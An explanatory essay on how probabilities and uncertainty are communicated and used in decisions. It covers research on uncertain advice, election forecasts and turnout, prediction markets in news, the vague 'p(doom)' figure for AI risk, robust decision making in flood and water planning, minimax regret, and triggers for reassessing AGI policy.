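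Someone listening to two pundits discuss the same election needs to compare one pundit's forecast with the other's. If one gives a much narrower range, that pundit may know more or may just be bolder.

### What people dislike about uncertain advice

Advisers might give exact numbers because they think audiences want certainty. Gaertig and Simmons (2018) tested whether audiences do in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, which reports 11 experiments with 4,806 participants. Participants received advice about an uncertain event and then made their own forecasts. They rated advisers who said they were "not sure" less favourably than confident ones, but did not mark advisers down for giving a range, stating a numerical probability or saying that one result was "more likely" than another.

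Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* mentions one exception: participants disliked it when a confident adviser added "probably". When they had to choose between two advisers, most chose the one whose advice included uncertainty. In newer experiments, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) added confidence intervals to an adviser's numerical estimates. In all but one experiment, participants were more inclined to choose the adviser's forecast over their own when it included an interval, though not every difference was statistically significant.

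Honest forecasters can say "between 40% and 70%" without losing their audience's trust. Someone with no idea whether a government will fall also benefits from using a number, because they would lose credibility by saying "I'm not sure" but apparently not by saying "about 60%".

Agencies that publish official statistics sometimes fear that people will stop trusting a figure if they see how uncertain it is. Anne Marthe van der Bles and her colleagues tested this in 2020 with 5,780 people in five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website. Showing a numerical range lowered trust only slightly. Verbal statements of uncertainty lowered it more, though *"I am certain" is less credible than "It is certain"* (2024) notes that they reduced trust in the figures but not in their source.

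*Effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* (2022) describes three experiments in which 6,489 people read public health information, with the evidence labelled as high, low or uncertain quality, or not labelled at all. People trusted and used the information less when the evidence was labelled as low or uncertain quality. Those who saw no label reacted much like those who were told that the evidence was good. If the same is true of forecasts, people who see a percentage with no note about the quality of the evidence will react much as if they had been told it was good.

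Replacing the number with a word doesn't solve the problem. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very likely" for a chance of at least 90%. In a 2014 study across 24 countries, David Budescu and colleagues found that people interpreted the panel's phrases as closer to 50% than the scientists intended. Printing the numerical range beside the phrase brought readers' interpretations closer to the official meaning.

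### Numbers for national security officials

*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports survey experiments with national security professionals. Participants who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions than those who received verbal ones, and more open to gathering further information. This is the opposite of what might happen if exact numbers gave officials an illusion of rigour, as intelligence agencies have feared, and so made them too ready to act.

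A number may have this effect because it makes the chance of failure harder to overlook. An official told that a raid has a 70% chance of success can see that about three such raids in ten would fail, but one told that it is "likely to succeed" can assume whatever odds suit the plan, as Kennedy may have done with "a fair chance".

But participants who had to estimate the probabilities themselves became more overconfident when they used numbers, especially if they were poor at the task. The illusion of rigour may therefore be a bigger danger to analysts who produce numbers than to officials who read them. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser think training might correct this, which fits the Good Judgment Project's experience with an hour of instruction.

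The decisions were hypothetical, so waiting for more information had no consequences. In practice, the delay can let a target escape. The experiments also measured how cautious people became, not whether they made better decisions, and caution improves a decision only if the risky action would have been a mistake.

### When 87% looks like a landslide

Election forecasts reach a much larger audience. Before the 2016 US presidential election, forecasters' estimates of Hillary Clinton's chance of beating Donald Trump ranged from 70% to 99%. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) studied how readers interpret such figures by showing 4,151 members of a Pew Research Center survey panel a forecast for an imaginary Senate race. Some saw the candidate's expected share of the vote, some saw the chance of winning, and some saw both.

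The table shows average answers for a candidate well ahead in the polls. The researchers meant both figures, 55% of the vote and an 87% chance of winning, to describe the same race.

| What participants saw | Share of the vote they expected | Chance of winning they gave |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

People who saw the 87% expected the candidate to get nearly two-thirds of the vote, which would be a landslide. They also reported being more certain about who would win. Many seem to have confused vote share with the chance of winning, since 38% of all participants gave the same number for both. Among those who saw only a chance of winning, 8.6% gave a vote share within one point of it.

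The two forecasts were not exactly equivalent. Half of those who saw a vote share also saw a margin of error of 2 points, and if that were the only uncertainty, a candidate with 55% would be practically certain to win. The 87% reflects the wider spread between individual polls. This mismatch probably made little difference to the results, because participants answered the same way whether or not they saw the margin of error.

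A small polling lead can produce a high probability of victory even when the calculation is correct. In *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020), the American statistician Andrew Gelman gives the example of a candidate with 52% of the two-party vote and a standard error of 2 points. The candidate is one standard error ahead of a tie, which in a normal distribution means an 84% chance of finishing above 50%. A newspaper could report the same poll as an 84% chance of victory or as a "statistical dead heat", since 52% is within the usual 4-point margin of error of a tie.

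*High Chances and Close Margins* (Urminsky, Shen and Nero, 2018) compared forecasts of a candidate's chance of winning with forecasts of vote share. Gelman describes one of Urminsky and Shen's studies, in which 1,163 people saw forecasts of the 2016 election. Those who saw Clinton's chance of winning expected her to get 60.5% of the vote, when the forecast was 52.6%. Those who saw her forecast vote share underestimated her chance of winning.

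The same thing happens with sport. Before a basketball game in October 2017, the Golden State Warriors had an 84% chance of beating the Washington Wizards, or an expected lead of 10 points. Chicago Booth Review's *How Opinion Polls Are Presented Affects How We Understand Them* reports that people bet more money on basketball games when they saw the chance of winning than when they saw the expected lead, however well they knew the sport. Showing both numbers helped only a little in the Senate experiment. Among people who saw both, 34% still gave the same answer to the two questions, compared with 40% of the others.

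### Did forecasts keep voters at home?

People who think an election is already decided may not bother to vote. Westwood and colleagues tested this with a game in which 1,171 people played five rounds. Each player belonged to one of two teams, saw a forecast and could pay $1 to vote for their team. Players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it didn't.

A deciding vote was worth $4, so paying to vote made financial sense only if the chance of casting one was above 25%. People voted far more often than this justified, but they voted less when the forecast was lopsided. Compared with even odds, a 70% chance of one team winning reduced voting by 3.4 percentage points, and a 90% chance reduced it by 6.9. Changes in the expected vote share had no detectable effect, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule one out.

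Outside the laboratory, Westwood and colleagues found that Americans who expected one candidate to "win by quite a bit" were about 2.5% less likely to vote. In 2016, more than 30% of Democrats expected Clinton to win comfortably. She lost Michigan by 0.2 percentage points, Pennsylvania by 0.7 and Wisconsin by 0.8. The audience for forecasts was mostly on the left, so any effect on turnout would have hurt Clinton more than Trump.

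Nate Silver, whose website FiveThirtyEight had made such forecasts popular, said the paper should not have been published. He argued that its experiment showed that people were underconfident. Gelman couldn't see where the paper showed this, but Silver may have been thinking of the participants who read "87%" and then gave the candidate a 70% chance. He was right that this answer was underconfident, but the same people expected a landslide. The survey couldn't determine which of the two beliefs affects turnout.

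The marketing researcher Oleg Urminsky objected that he and Shen had found no statistically significant effect on whether people *intended* to vote, in four studies with 854 participants altogether. Westwood's team replied that intentions are a poor test because saying you will vote takes no effort. In their own survey, 93% said they would vote, which left little room for a forecast to change anything. Urminsky also pointed out that people misread a forecast most when one candidate is far ahead, and that a great many people would have to stay at home to change the result of such a race.

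Gelman concluded that he didn't know whether forecasts could swing an election. He supposed that people who follow forecasts are 5% less likely to vote and that two-thirds of them are Democrats. If these people made up a fifth of all voters, the Democrats would lose a net 0.33 percentage points. Clinton lost Michigan by less than that and Pennsylvania by more than twice as much. The game shows that a forecast can discourage people from paying a dollar to vote, but it leaves out civic duty, campaigning and everything else that brings people to the polls.

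The risk would be easier to defend if people knew that the forecasts were good. A 2024 paper by Justin Grimmer, Dean Knox and Westwood, quoted in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024), argues that there have been too few presidential elections to tell. Distinguishing a correct 70% forecast from a 60% one would require roughly 340 questions, or about 1,360 years of elections at one every four years. Results from the 50 states help less than 50 independent tests would, because polling errors in different states tend to go the same way.

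Silver himself warned after the 2016 election that "People associate numbers with precision", and the Washington Monthly quoted the passage back at him seven years later.

### Percentages that nobody can check

An election forecast has a definite event, a date and usually a published method, but a percentage in a newspaper column or an interview often has none of these. For example, a columnist might write that there is "a 70% chance the coalition won't survive" without giving a deadline, a source for the 70% or a record of earlier forecasts.

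An exact percentage for the chance that a coalition will fall sounds like a measurement, even though it is just as hard to check as the statement "The coalition may well fall." Oppenheimer says sports pundits are notorious for reporting numbers with far more precision than is justified.

The columnist could make the forecast useful with another sentence or two. They could write that the prime minister has a 70% chance of leaving office before 31 December, and that six of the ten events they gave a 70% chance last year happened.

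### What does "p(doom)" mean?

The best-known number of this kind is p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. A critic was already using the term in 2010 to mock an organisation that warned of doom while asking for donations. It became much more popular after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and interviewers now ask AI researchers, executives and politicians for theirs. The evidence behind such estimates is weak, and even a person with settled views could give many different answers.

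Someone might think there is a 40% chance that superintelligent AI will exist by 2050 and an 80% chance by 2100. If it does, they see a 25% chance that people will soon lose control of it for good, including a 10% chance that everyone dies. If it were built today with today's methods, they would put the chance of losing control at 60%.

| What the listener means by p(doom) | The same person's answer |
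|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction by 2050 | 4% |
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 8% |
| People permanently lose control to AI by 2100 | 20% |
| People lose control if superintelligent AI is built | 25% |
| People lose control if it is built now, with today's methods | 60% |

When an interviewer asks only for "your p(doom)", meaning the probability of an AI catastrophe, people's answers may refer to different outcomes. Some people don't count it as doom if AI kills nearly all of humanity but keeps a few thousand people alive. Others include a slow loss of human influence over centuries. Two people who both say 20% may therefore agree about very little, but they will probably think they agree.

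The answer also shows which side someone is on. People in AI circles call those who give high numbers "doomers", and a very low number can mark someone as a supporter of faster development. In 2023, Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, gave 15% in an interview and presented it as the optimistic view. A 15% chance of disaster is optimistic only in comparison with the much higher numbers that other people were giving.

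Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has warned for two decades that AI could kill everyone. He dislikes the term, though some people assumed he had invented it. He thinks that swapping these numbers reveals little about how people expect events to unfold, and that turning a vague intuition into a number may distort it. In 2008 he wrote that "Numbers should come from numbers," advising against producing numerical probabilities by non-numerical methods.

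Yudkowsky would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction than for a probability. A person who answers "safety tests before release" and one who answers "a worldwide ban" see the problem differently, even if both would have put the probability at 30%. But no policy removes the risk completely, so a listener still needs to know how much remaining risk each person would accept.

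Liron Shapira, who asks guests for their p(doom) on his show Doom Debates, defends the question because it exposes disagreement quickly. More than a third of his guests give an answer below 10% or above 90%, or object to giving one. In a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy writer Dean Ball, Tegmark said more than 90% and Ball less than 0.1%. Shapira thought knowing this made the rest of their policy argument much easier to follow. Answers in words might have hidden the gap, because a researcher who expects disaster and one who merely wants more safety funding can both say that the risk is "high".

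Shapira himself estimates that an answer carries only about one bit of information, roughly as much as a yes or no. His defence therefore supports asking the question but gives no reason to care whether someone says 30% or 40%. "Below 1%", "somewhere in the middle" and "above 90%" would be nearly as informative, and few listeners would mistake them for measurements.

### Market prices in the news

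News organisations have begun to use percentages from prediction markets, which are easier to check. In December 2025, CNN and the business channel CNBC announced partnerships with Kalshi, an American market. In January 2026, Dow Jones, which publishes the *Wall Street Journal*, announced one with Kalshi's rival Polymarket. When a contract that pays $1 if an event happens is trading at 62 cents, a presenter can say that the market gives the event a 62% chance.

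Unlike most pundits' figures, a prediction market's percentage has a specified event, a deadline and written rules, and somebody loses money if it is wrong. The rules can still leave room for dispute about whether the event happened. In 2025, Polymarket traders bet more than $200 million on whether the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. He appeared at a NATO summit in a black jacket and matching trousers, which many news reports called a suit. After a long dispute, the market resolved as "no".

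The study of a million forecasts and contracts across 12 subjects suggests that market prices are fairly well calibrated on average. They are less reliable near zero. Constantin Bürgi, Wanying Deng and Karl Whelan examined more than 300,000 Kalshi prices in 2025 and found that people who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money. At that rate, an event priced at 5 cents happens about 2% of the time, so a reporter who turns the price into "a 5% chance" states more than twice the actual risk.

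Low prices in prediction markets can stay too high because correcting them isn't worth the trouble. In the spring of 2025, a Polymarket contract on whether Jesus Christ would return that year traded at about 3 cents. Someone sure that he wouldn't could pay 97 cents to receive $1 at the end of the year, a return of about 3%. A savings account offered a similar return without the risk of a dispute over the rules, so the price reflected interest rates more than religious belief.

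Thin trading causes a different problem. Suppose the highest offer to buy a contract is 25 cents and the lowest offer to sell is 35. Polymarket would show the midpoint, 30%, even if nobody had traded at that price. If the gap is wider than 10 cents, Polymarket shows the price of the last trade, which may be days old. In a thinly traded market, a few hundred dollars can move the percentage by several points. A viewer who sees "30%" on television can't tell whether it comes from a market like this or from one with millions of dollars behind it.

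A large market can also depend heavily on one person. Before the 2024 US presidential election, a French trader used several Polymarket accounts to bet tens of millions of dollars on Trump. He had paid for his own polls, and he was right. But anyone who read the price as the combined judgment of thousands of people missed that it partly reflected the size of one trader's bets.

Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang of Vanderbilt University studied more than 2,500 political markets from the last five weeks of that campaign. Market prices favoured the outcome that happened 93% of the time on PredictIt, 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. PredictIt was the smallest of the three exchanges and limited how much each person could bet. The exchanges did not all offer the same contracts, so these percentages do not reliably rank them. But even identical contracts traded at different prices on different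 exchanges, so a news organisation's choice of partner could change the number its audience saw.

Market prices and published forecasts can influence each other. On the night of the 2018 congressional elections, FiveThirtyEight's live forecast processed the early results incorrectly and briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House of Representatives. Westwood and colleagues report that the Republicans' price on PredictIt rose above 50% at about the same time, and that US government bond yields jumped briefly. A journalist who cited the forecast and the market as separate evidence would have counted the same mistake twice.

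Readers can also mistake a prediction market's price for a vote share, as they do with other win probabilities. At times in October 2024, Polymarket's price put Trump's chance of winning above 60%. He won with 49.8% of the popular vote. A news report could reduce the confusion by printing the expected vote share beside the price, along with how much money it would take to move the price by five points.

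## Choosing without relying on one probability

People may have to act even when they don't trust a probability estimate, but they often don't need an exact one. If a precaution costs 10 and would prevent a loss of 200, it saves money on average when the chance of the loss is above 10/200, or 5%, the break-even probability. If experts' estimates run from 10% to 40%, the precaution is worth taking whichever estimate is right. If the estimates run from 1% to 20%, the decision depends on whether the probability is above or below 5%.

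Even then, the break-even figure shows which evidence would help. Lowering the top estimate from 20% to 4% would put it below break-even and rule out the precaution, while lowering it to 15% would leave the choice open. The figure also helps show how much a wrong choice would lose. If the true chance is 1%, taking the precaution wastes 8, because it prevents an expected loss of only 2, and if the chance is 20%, it prevents an expected loss of 40, so skipping it forgoes a net benefit of 30.

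The calculation depends on the other figures being right. A precaution that prevents only half the loss has a break-even probability of 10%, and someone who would be ruined by a loss of 200 has reason to pay even when the chance is below 5%. But many disputes about probabilities don't affect the decision. The skeptic in the 2023 study of AI risk thought that a 1% chance of mass death called for the same policy as a 25% chance, in effect treating both as far above break-even.

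### Which assumptions would change the decision?

The same approach works with several unknowns. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers stopped covering commercial buildings against terrorism. In 2002, Congress promised to compensate insurers for very large losses if they offered the cover again. When the law came up for renewal in 2007, nobody could say how likely another huge attack was, and therefore whether renewal would save taxpayers money.

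*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how RAND analysts tested the federal terrorism insurance law in a model, using thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain quantities. The two that mattered most were the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would decide to pay. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office had assumed that Congress would pay nothing, and concluded that the law would cost taxpayers money. At almost any other level of compensation, the law saved money. People who disagreed about the chance of a large attack could therefore discuss an easier question, whether Congress would refuse to compensate uninsured property owners after one.

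Congress renewed the law. RAND says its analysis contributed significantly to the debate, but that is RAND's assessment of its own work.

### Testing a plan against many futures

RAND's name for this approach is robust decision making. A robust plan is one that does reasonably well across a wide range of possible futures, even if another plan would do better in the most likely one. Analysts start with a plan instead of a forecast, and use a model to find out what would make the plan fail. Lempert and colleagues illustrate the steps with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water to a fast-growing part of Southern California:

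1. Propose a plan. In 2005, the agency planned to increase its use of groundwater by 75% and of recycled water by 600%. It had not considered climate change.
2. Run the plan through many futures. In a project that began in 2007, RAND tested it in 200 cases up to 2030, each with different assumptions about the climate, the price of imported water, water-saving technology and the agency's ability to meet its own targets.
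3. Find where it fails. The agency counted a case as a failure if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the original estimate. The plan failed in about 120 cases. The main danger was a combination of three things: at least 10% less rain and snow, at least 3% less of it seeping into the ground, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water than expected.
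4. Revise the plan and test it again. RAND added a check every five years on the gap between projected supply and demand, with corrective action if the gap grew too large. This change alone cut the failures to about 30.

The agency chose a version that also expanded recycling and the storage of surplus water early on. This version failed in 25 cases. A plan with every improvement RAND considered would have removed nearly all the failures, but it was the hardest to carry out. The agency had to decide how much extra difficulty to accept to prevent more failures.

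Nobody had to agree on the probability of a drier climate before starting. Lempert and colleagues report that even some customers who doubted climate change supported the plan. That makes sense, because someone who thinks a drought is unlikely loses little by agreeing to check the water supply every five years.

### Plans that change with the evidence

London's flood defences are a larger example of a plan with built-in checks. The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river, protects central London against a storm tide with a 1-in-1,000 chance of occurring in any year. Rising seas will eventually make the barrier inadequate, but nobody knows exactly when. In 2012, the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published Thames Estuary 2100, a plan for the rest of the century.

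Officials adjust the Thames Estuary 2100 plan as conditions change instead of relying on one forecast of sea level. According to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a review of the plan's first ten years, they track ten indicators, including sea level, the condition of the defences and the number of people at risk. They check these every five years and revise the whole plan every ten. The planned wall heights stay the same, but the dates for raising the walls can change. At Southend, near the mouth of the river, the sea rose by an average of 1.4 mm a year from 1911 to 2018, but by 3.6 mm a year from 1990 to 2018. If a wall needs raising once the sea has risen another 15 cm, that would take about 107 years at the slower rate and about 42 at the faster one.

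Some indicators have a definite limit. The Environment Agency wants to close the barrier no more than 50 times a year on average, because more frequent closures would leave too little time for maintenance. Officials can estimate when closures will reach that limit and raise the walls upstream before then, so that more high tides can pass safely with the barrier open.

The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* shows how the dates have changed.

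| Step | Deadline in 2012 | Deadline in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise the defences upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Decide how to upgrade or replace the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the upgraded or new barrier working | 2070 | 2070 |

In 2012, upgrading the Thames Barrier or building a new one further downstream at Long Reach looked like the best options. By 2023, the costs and benefits of all the options had become much more similar, so the Environment Agency kept them all open. If it had committed to one in 2012, it would have ruled out alternatives that now look nearly as good.

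An adaptive plan still needs forecasts. Officials can wait for more data before choosing a barrier, but they have to choose by 2040 for it to be working by 2070, so they must judge the sea level at least 30 years ahead. For the review, they used the highest rate of sea-level rise in the UK's 2018 climate projections. They also depend on other people to act, since the Environment Agency owns only 12% of the estuary's flood defences.

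### Choosing by regret

A simplified version of the flood problem shows how a town might choose without probabilities. The town can build no defence, a full defence now, or a staged defence that it can raise later. The table gives the total loss, including building costs, for three levels of flooding.

| Option | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0 | 40 | 100 |
| Full defence | 50 | 50 | 50 |
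| Staged defence | 15 | 35 | 60 |

An option's regret is its loss minus the smallest loss the town could have had at that level of flooding. If flooding is high, the best option is full defence, with a loss of 50. Having no defence leads to a loss of 100, so its regret is 50.

| Option | Low | Middle | High | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0 | 5 | 50 | 50 |
| Full defence | 50 | 15 | 0 | 50 |
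| Staged defence | 15 | 0 | 10 | 15 |

Leonard Savage's minimax regret rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Here that option is staged defence, which will leave the town at most 15 worse off than if it had known the future, whatever happens.

Other rules can lead to different choices. Someone who looks only at the worst possible *loss* will choose full defence, which never loses more than 50. If the town could assign probabilities of 80% to low flooding, 15% to middle and 5% to high, the expected losses would be 11 for no defence, 20.25 for staged defence and 50 for full defence, so building nothing would have the lowest expected loss.

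The town can combine the table with a break-even calculation. If the chance of middle flooding stays at 15%, staged defence has the lowest expected loss whenever the chance of high flooding is between about 22% and 71%. If the council trusts the 5% estimate, it should build nothing unless it is unusually afraid of large losses. But if its experts' estimates range from 25% to 60%, it can choose staged defence without settling their dispute.

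### How likelihood comes back in

Somebody still has to decide which futures go in the table. Suppose an engineer adds extreme flooding, with losses of 1,000 for no defence, 400 for full defence and 900 for staged defence. The worst regret of staged defence rises from 15 to 500, while that of full defence stays at 50. Under the minimax regret rule, the town should now build the full defence, even if extreme flooding has a one-in-a-billion chance. To leave extreme flooding out, someone has to decide that it is too unlikely to matter, which is a judgment about probability.

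Judgments of this kind also affect the water study, because the number of cases in which a plan fails depends on how the analysts chose the cases. A plan that fails in 120 of 200 cases would have failed more often if they had included more dry futures. Readers can easily mistake such a count for a forecast that the plan has a 60% chance of failing.

Robust decision making is less exposed to far-fetched futures than a pure worst-case rule, because analysts can look for plans that do acceptably in most cases. They can also leave the question of likelihood until the end. Once the water agency knew that its plan was vulnerable to one combination of three changes, it only had to ask whether that combination was likely enough to justify the extra work. That is much easier than agreeing on a probability for every possible climate, though it is still a judgment about likelihood. (People who represent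 their beliefs by a range of probabilities can also test a plan against each probability in the range.)

When options are compared by regret, adding one that nobody wants can also change the choice between two others. Suppose the town faces the three original levels of flooding, and an insurer offers it a policy instead of a defence. The policy costs 65 and pays 160 if flooding is high, so the town would lose 65, 105 or 5.

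| Option | Worst regret without the policy | Worst regret with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 50 | 95 |
| Full defence | 50 | 50 |
| Staged defence | 15 | 55 |
| Insurance policy | – | 70 |

The policy has a worse regret than either defence, so the town won't buy it. But the offer makes full defence look better than staged defence, although neither has changed. A defender of the rule can reply that people do regret missing a good opportunity. Still, it is awkward for a public body if anyone can change its decision by adding a bad proposal. Comparisons of expected loss or worst loss don't have this problem.

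### "I don't know"

The economists John Kay and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, would do without most of these calculations. In *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), they argue that people often understand too little about what drives events to assign them probabilities. On NYU Stern's *Radical Uncertainty* page, they call it "misguided" to attach subjective probabilities to all possible future events and say this leads to "spurious precision".

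They would rather decision-makers ask "What is going on here?" and use rules of thumb and stories that make sense of the situation. *Well-argued but not particularly deep*, a reader's review on Bookrastinating, quotes their main recommendation to organise action around a "reference narrative" while staying open to the possibility that it is false. For example, a bank might plan on the story that house prices will keep rising slowly, but regularly ask what would happen if they fell.

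In their book, published in March 2020, Kay and King told readers to expect an epidemic caused by "a virus which does not yet exist" (Kuper, 2020, *How to handle an uncertain future*). They later said that people knew pandemics were likely, but did not know enough to give a probability to a virus emerging from Wuhan in December 2019. They were right, but hardly anyone needed the probability of such a specific event. A health ministry deciding how many masks to store needed a rough probability of any serious pandemic in the next decade or so.

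The science writer Tom Chivers was exasperated by Kay and King's book. In *The madness of Mervyn King's uncertainty* (2020), he agrees that people trust their models too much and that many numbers are spuriously precise, but complains that Kay and King offer no usable alternative. People need numbers to decide how much to save for a pension or how much a country should spend on social care, and advice to have good judgment doesn't help anyone who lacks it. He also thinks that replacing "60%" with "likely" makes it easier for pundits to avoid admitting they were wrong.

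Kay and King say that the sensible answer to whether there will be another global financial crisis within ten years is "I don't know". Chivers replies that there have probably been two in the past century, so a forecaster could start at 20% and adjust for current conditions. By a standard statistical calculation, however, two crises in a hundred years are compatible with a chance anywhere from about 2% to about 50% per decade. The 20% is therefore a reasonable but very rough starting point, and Kay and King are still right that nobody knows the figure well.

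A base rate sometimes contributes little to an estimate, as another of Chivers's examples shows. Pakistan has about 32 million households, so he would start with a 1-in-32-million chance that Osama bin Laden was in any particular house, then adjust for the evidence. To reach even the 40% that Obama's more doubtful advisers gave, the evidence would have to multiply the odds by more than 20 million. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on judging the evidence, which Kay and King say no formula can do.

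He has a better reply to their claim that forecasters leave no room for surprises. For Bolivia's 2020 presidential election, Good Judgment's forecasters gave probabilities to four candidates and 3% to "Someone else or another outcome". The 3% may be too small, but anyone can check a few hundred such forecasts to see how often an unlisted outcome happened.

A break-even probability can use what both sides know. Suppose a stock of masks and ventilators costs £1 billion a decade and would save £50 billion in a pandemic. The stock is worth having if the chance of a pandemic is above 2% a decade. Kay and King's warning that people "must expect" an epidemic clearly implies a higher chance than that, so the ministry can act without a better estimate. But it can't calculate the 2% threshold if it refuses to use numbers.

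### Triggers for reassessing AI

A government can't plan around a single date for AGI when one survey gives 2047 or 2116 depending on how the question is worded. In a 2026 RAND report that language models mostly drafted under human review, Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use AGI forecasts to build scenarios rather than base policy on one estimate. They think governments should prepare for the early arrival of AGI as military planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan, without first agreeing on how likely it is.

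Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much each depends on when AGI arrives. Hiring technical experts and building the capacity to test AI systems would be useful whether it arrives in 2030 or 2050. Strict safety rules in the near term make sense mainly if it arrives early, and a wait-and-see approach to retraining workers makes sense only if it arrives late. For policies that depend on timing, they recommend setting triggers for reassessment, such as AI independently completing software projects that last several weeks or substantially automating more than half of AI research.

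Triggers need to be defined as carefully as forecasting questions. "More than half of AI research" could mean half of the tasks, half of the working hours or half of the valuable ideas, and a company might pass one of these thresholds years before another. A software project could count as automated if AI succeeds at it once, or only if AI succeeds in four out of five attempts. The Environment Agency can count how often it closes the Thames Barrier, but nobody outside the AI companies can easily measure what share of the companies' research is automated.

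The report also warns against treating triggers as "trip wires" that set off a fixed response. AI has already passed professional exams and other thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and policy did not change dramatically each time. Sarma and colleagues conclude that the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully anticipate. But the same history also supports a firmer commitment, because a government that promises only to reconsider its policy may do nothing. It could, for example, promise to hold a public review within 60 days without committing to an outcome.

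The Thames plan also depends on slow change. The sea rises by millimetres a year, so officials have decades to respond. Unemployment insurance and retraining programmes take years to set up, so if AI displaced workers suddenly, a trigger based on job losses would come too late. Sarma and colleagues therefore want governments to build these programmes first and use the job figures to decide when to expand them. For dangerous abilities, such as helping someone design a pathogen, they propose acting when tests show that an AI system has the ability, before the company releases it.

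One argument for early preparation is that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too soon. The RAND report accepts this for testing capacity, which is fairly cheap, but notes that the argument can justify almost any expense if taken far enough. Premature rules also do harm that is hard to see, such as preventing companies from starting and research from being done. Planning for the worst case doesn't help here, because each side can describe a terrible future that the other side's policy would cause.

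### Do these methods improve decisions?

The evidence is limited. *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which participants recommended a way to manage a fishery under great uncertainty, using a computer tool that presented either scenarios or forecasts. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but those with scenarios chose robust strategies significantly more often, largely because they paid more attention to the worst futures.

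This shows that scenarios change people's choices, but a robust strategy is better only if the bad futures are likely enough to justify its cost. People may already be too cautious when probabilities are vague. *Aided and unaided decisions with imprecise probabilities in the domain of losses*, by Budescu, Broomell and colleagues, had people choose between actions whose results depended on an urn with partly unknown contents, much like Ellsberg's. Participants preferred safe actions even when these cost much more, and the preference grew as the range of possible probabilities widened. Robert Lempert, who helped develop robust decision making, co-authored both studies.

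*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reports experiments with experts who were making real plans. In three workshops for American transport agencies, executives and planners judged investments for the next 30 years, such as roads, railways and ports. Each participant studied one scenario in detail and then heard how the investments had fared in the other scenarios.

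In one workshop, participants changed 55% of their judgments or their confidence in them, and in another they changed 69%. Their overall confidence hardly moved, with the average in the second workshop going from 0.811 to 0.814, but they came to prefer more flexible investments. There was no control group, because the agencies wanted to use everyone's advice, and a day of discussion with knowledgeable colleagues might have had the same effect without any scenarios.

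Phadnis and colleagues found only three earlier experiments on whether scenarios affect managers' judgment, all of which used students as subjects. The two that measured confidence reached opposite conclusions. The method's reputation owes much to the oil company Shell, which used scenarios and responded well when oil prices jumped in 1973. Companies that use scenarios tend to grow faster and earn more, but this may be because successful companies have more time and money for them.

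Real-world results are hard to interpret because so many other things affect them. A forecaster can be scored on hundreds of questions, but a city that builds one flood barrier never learns what would have happened with another. The fall from 120 failures to 25 in the water study doesn't establish how well the revised plan would work in practice, because the analysts tested it in the same model they had used to improve it. That test can't show how the plan would cope with a danger that the model leaves out.
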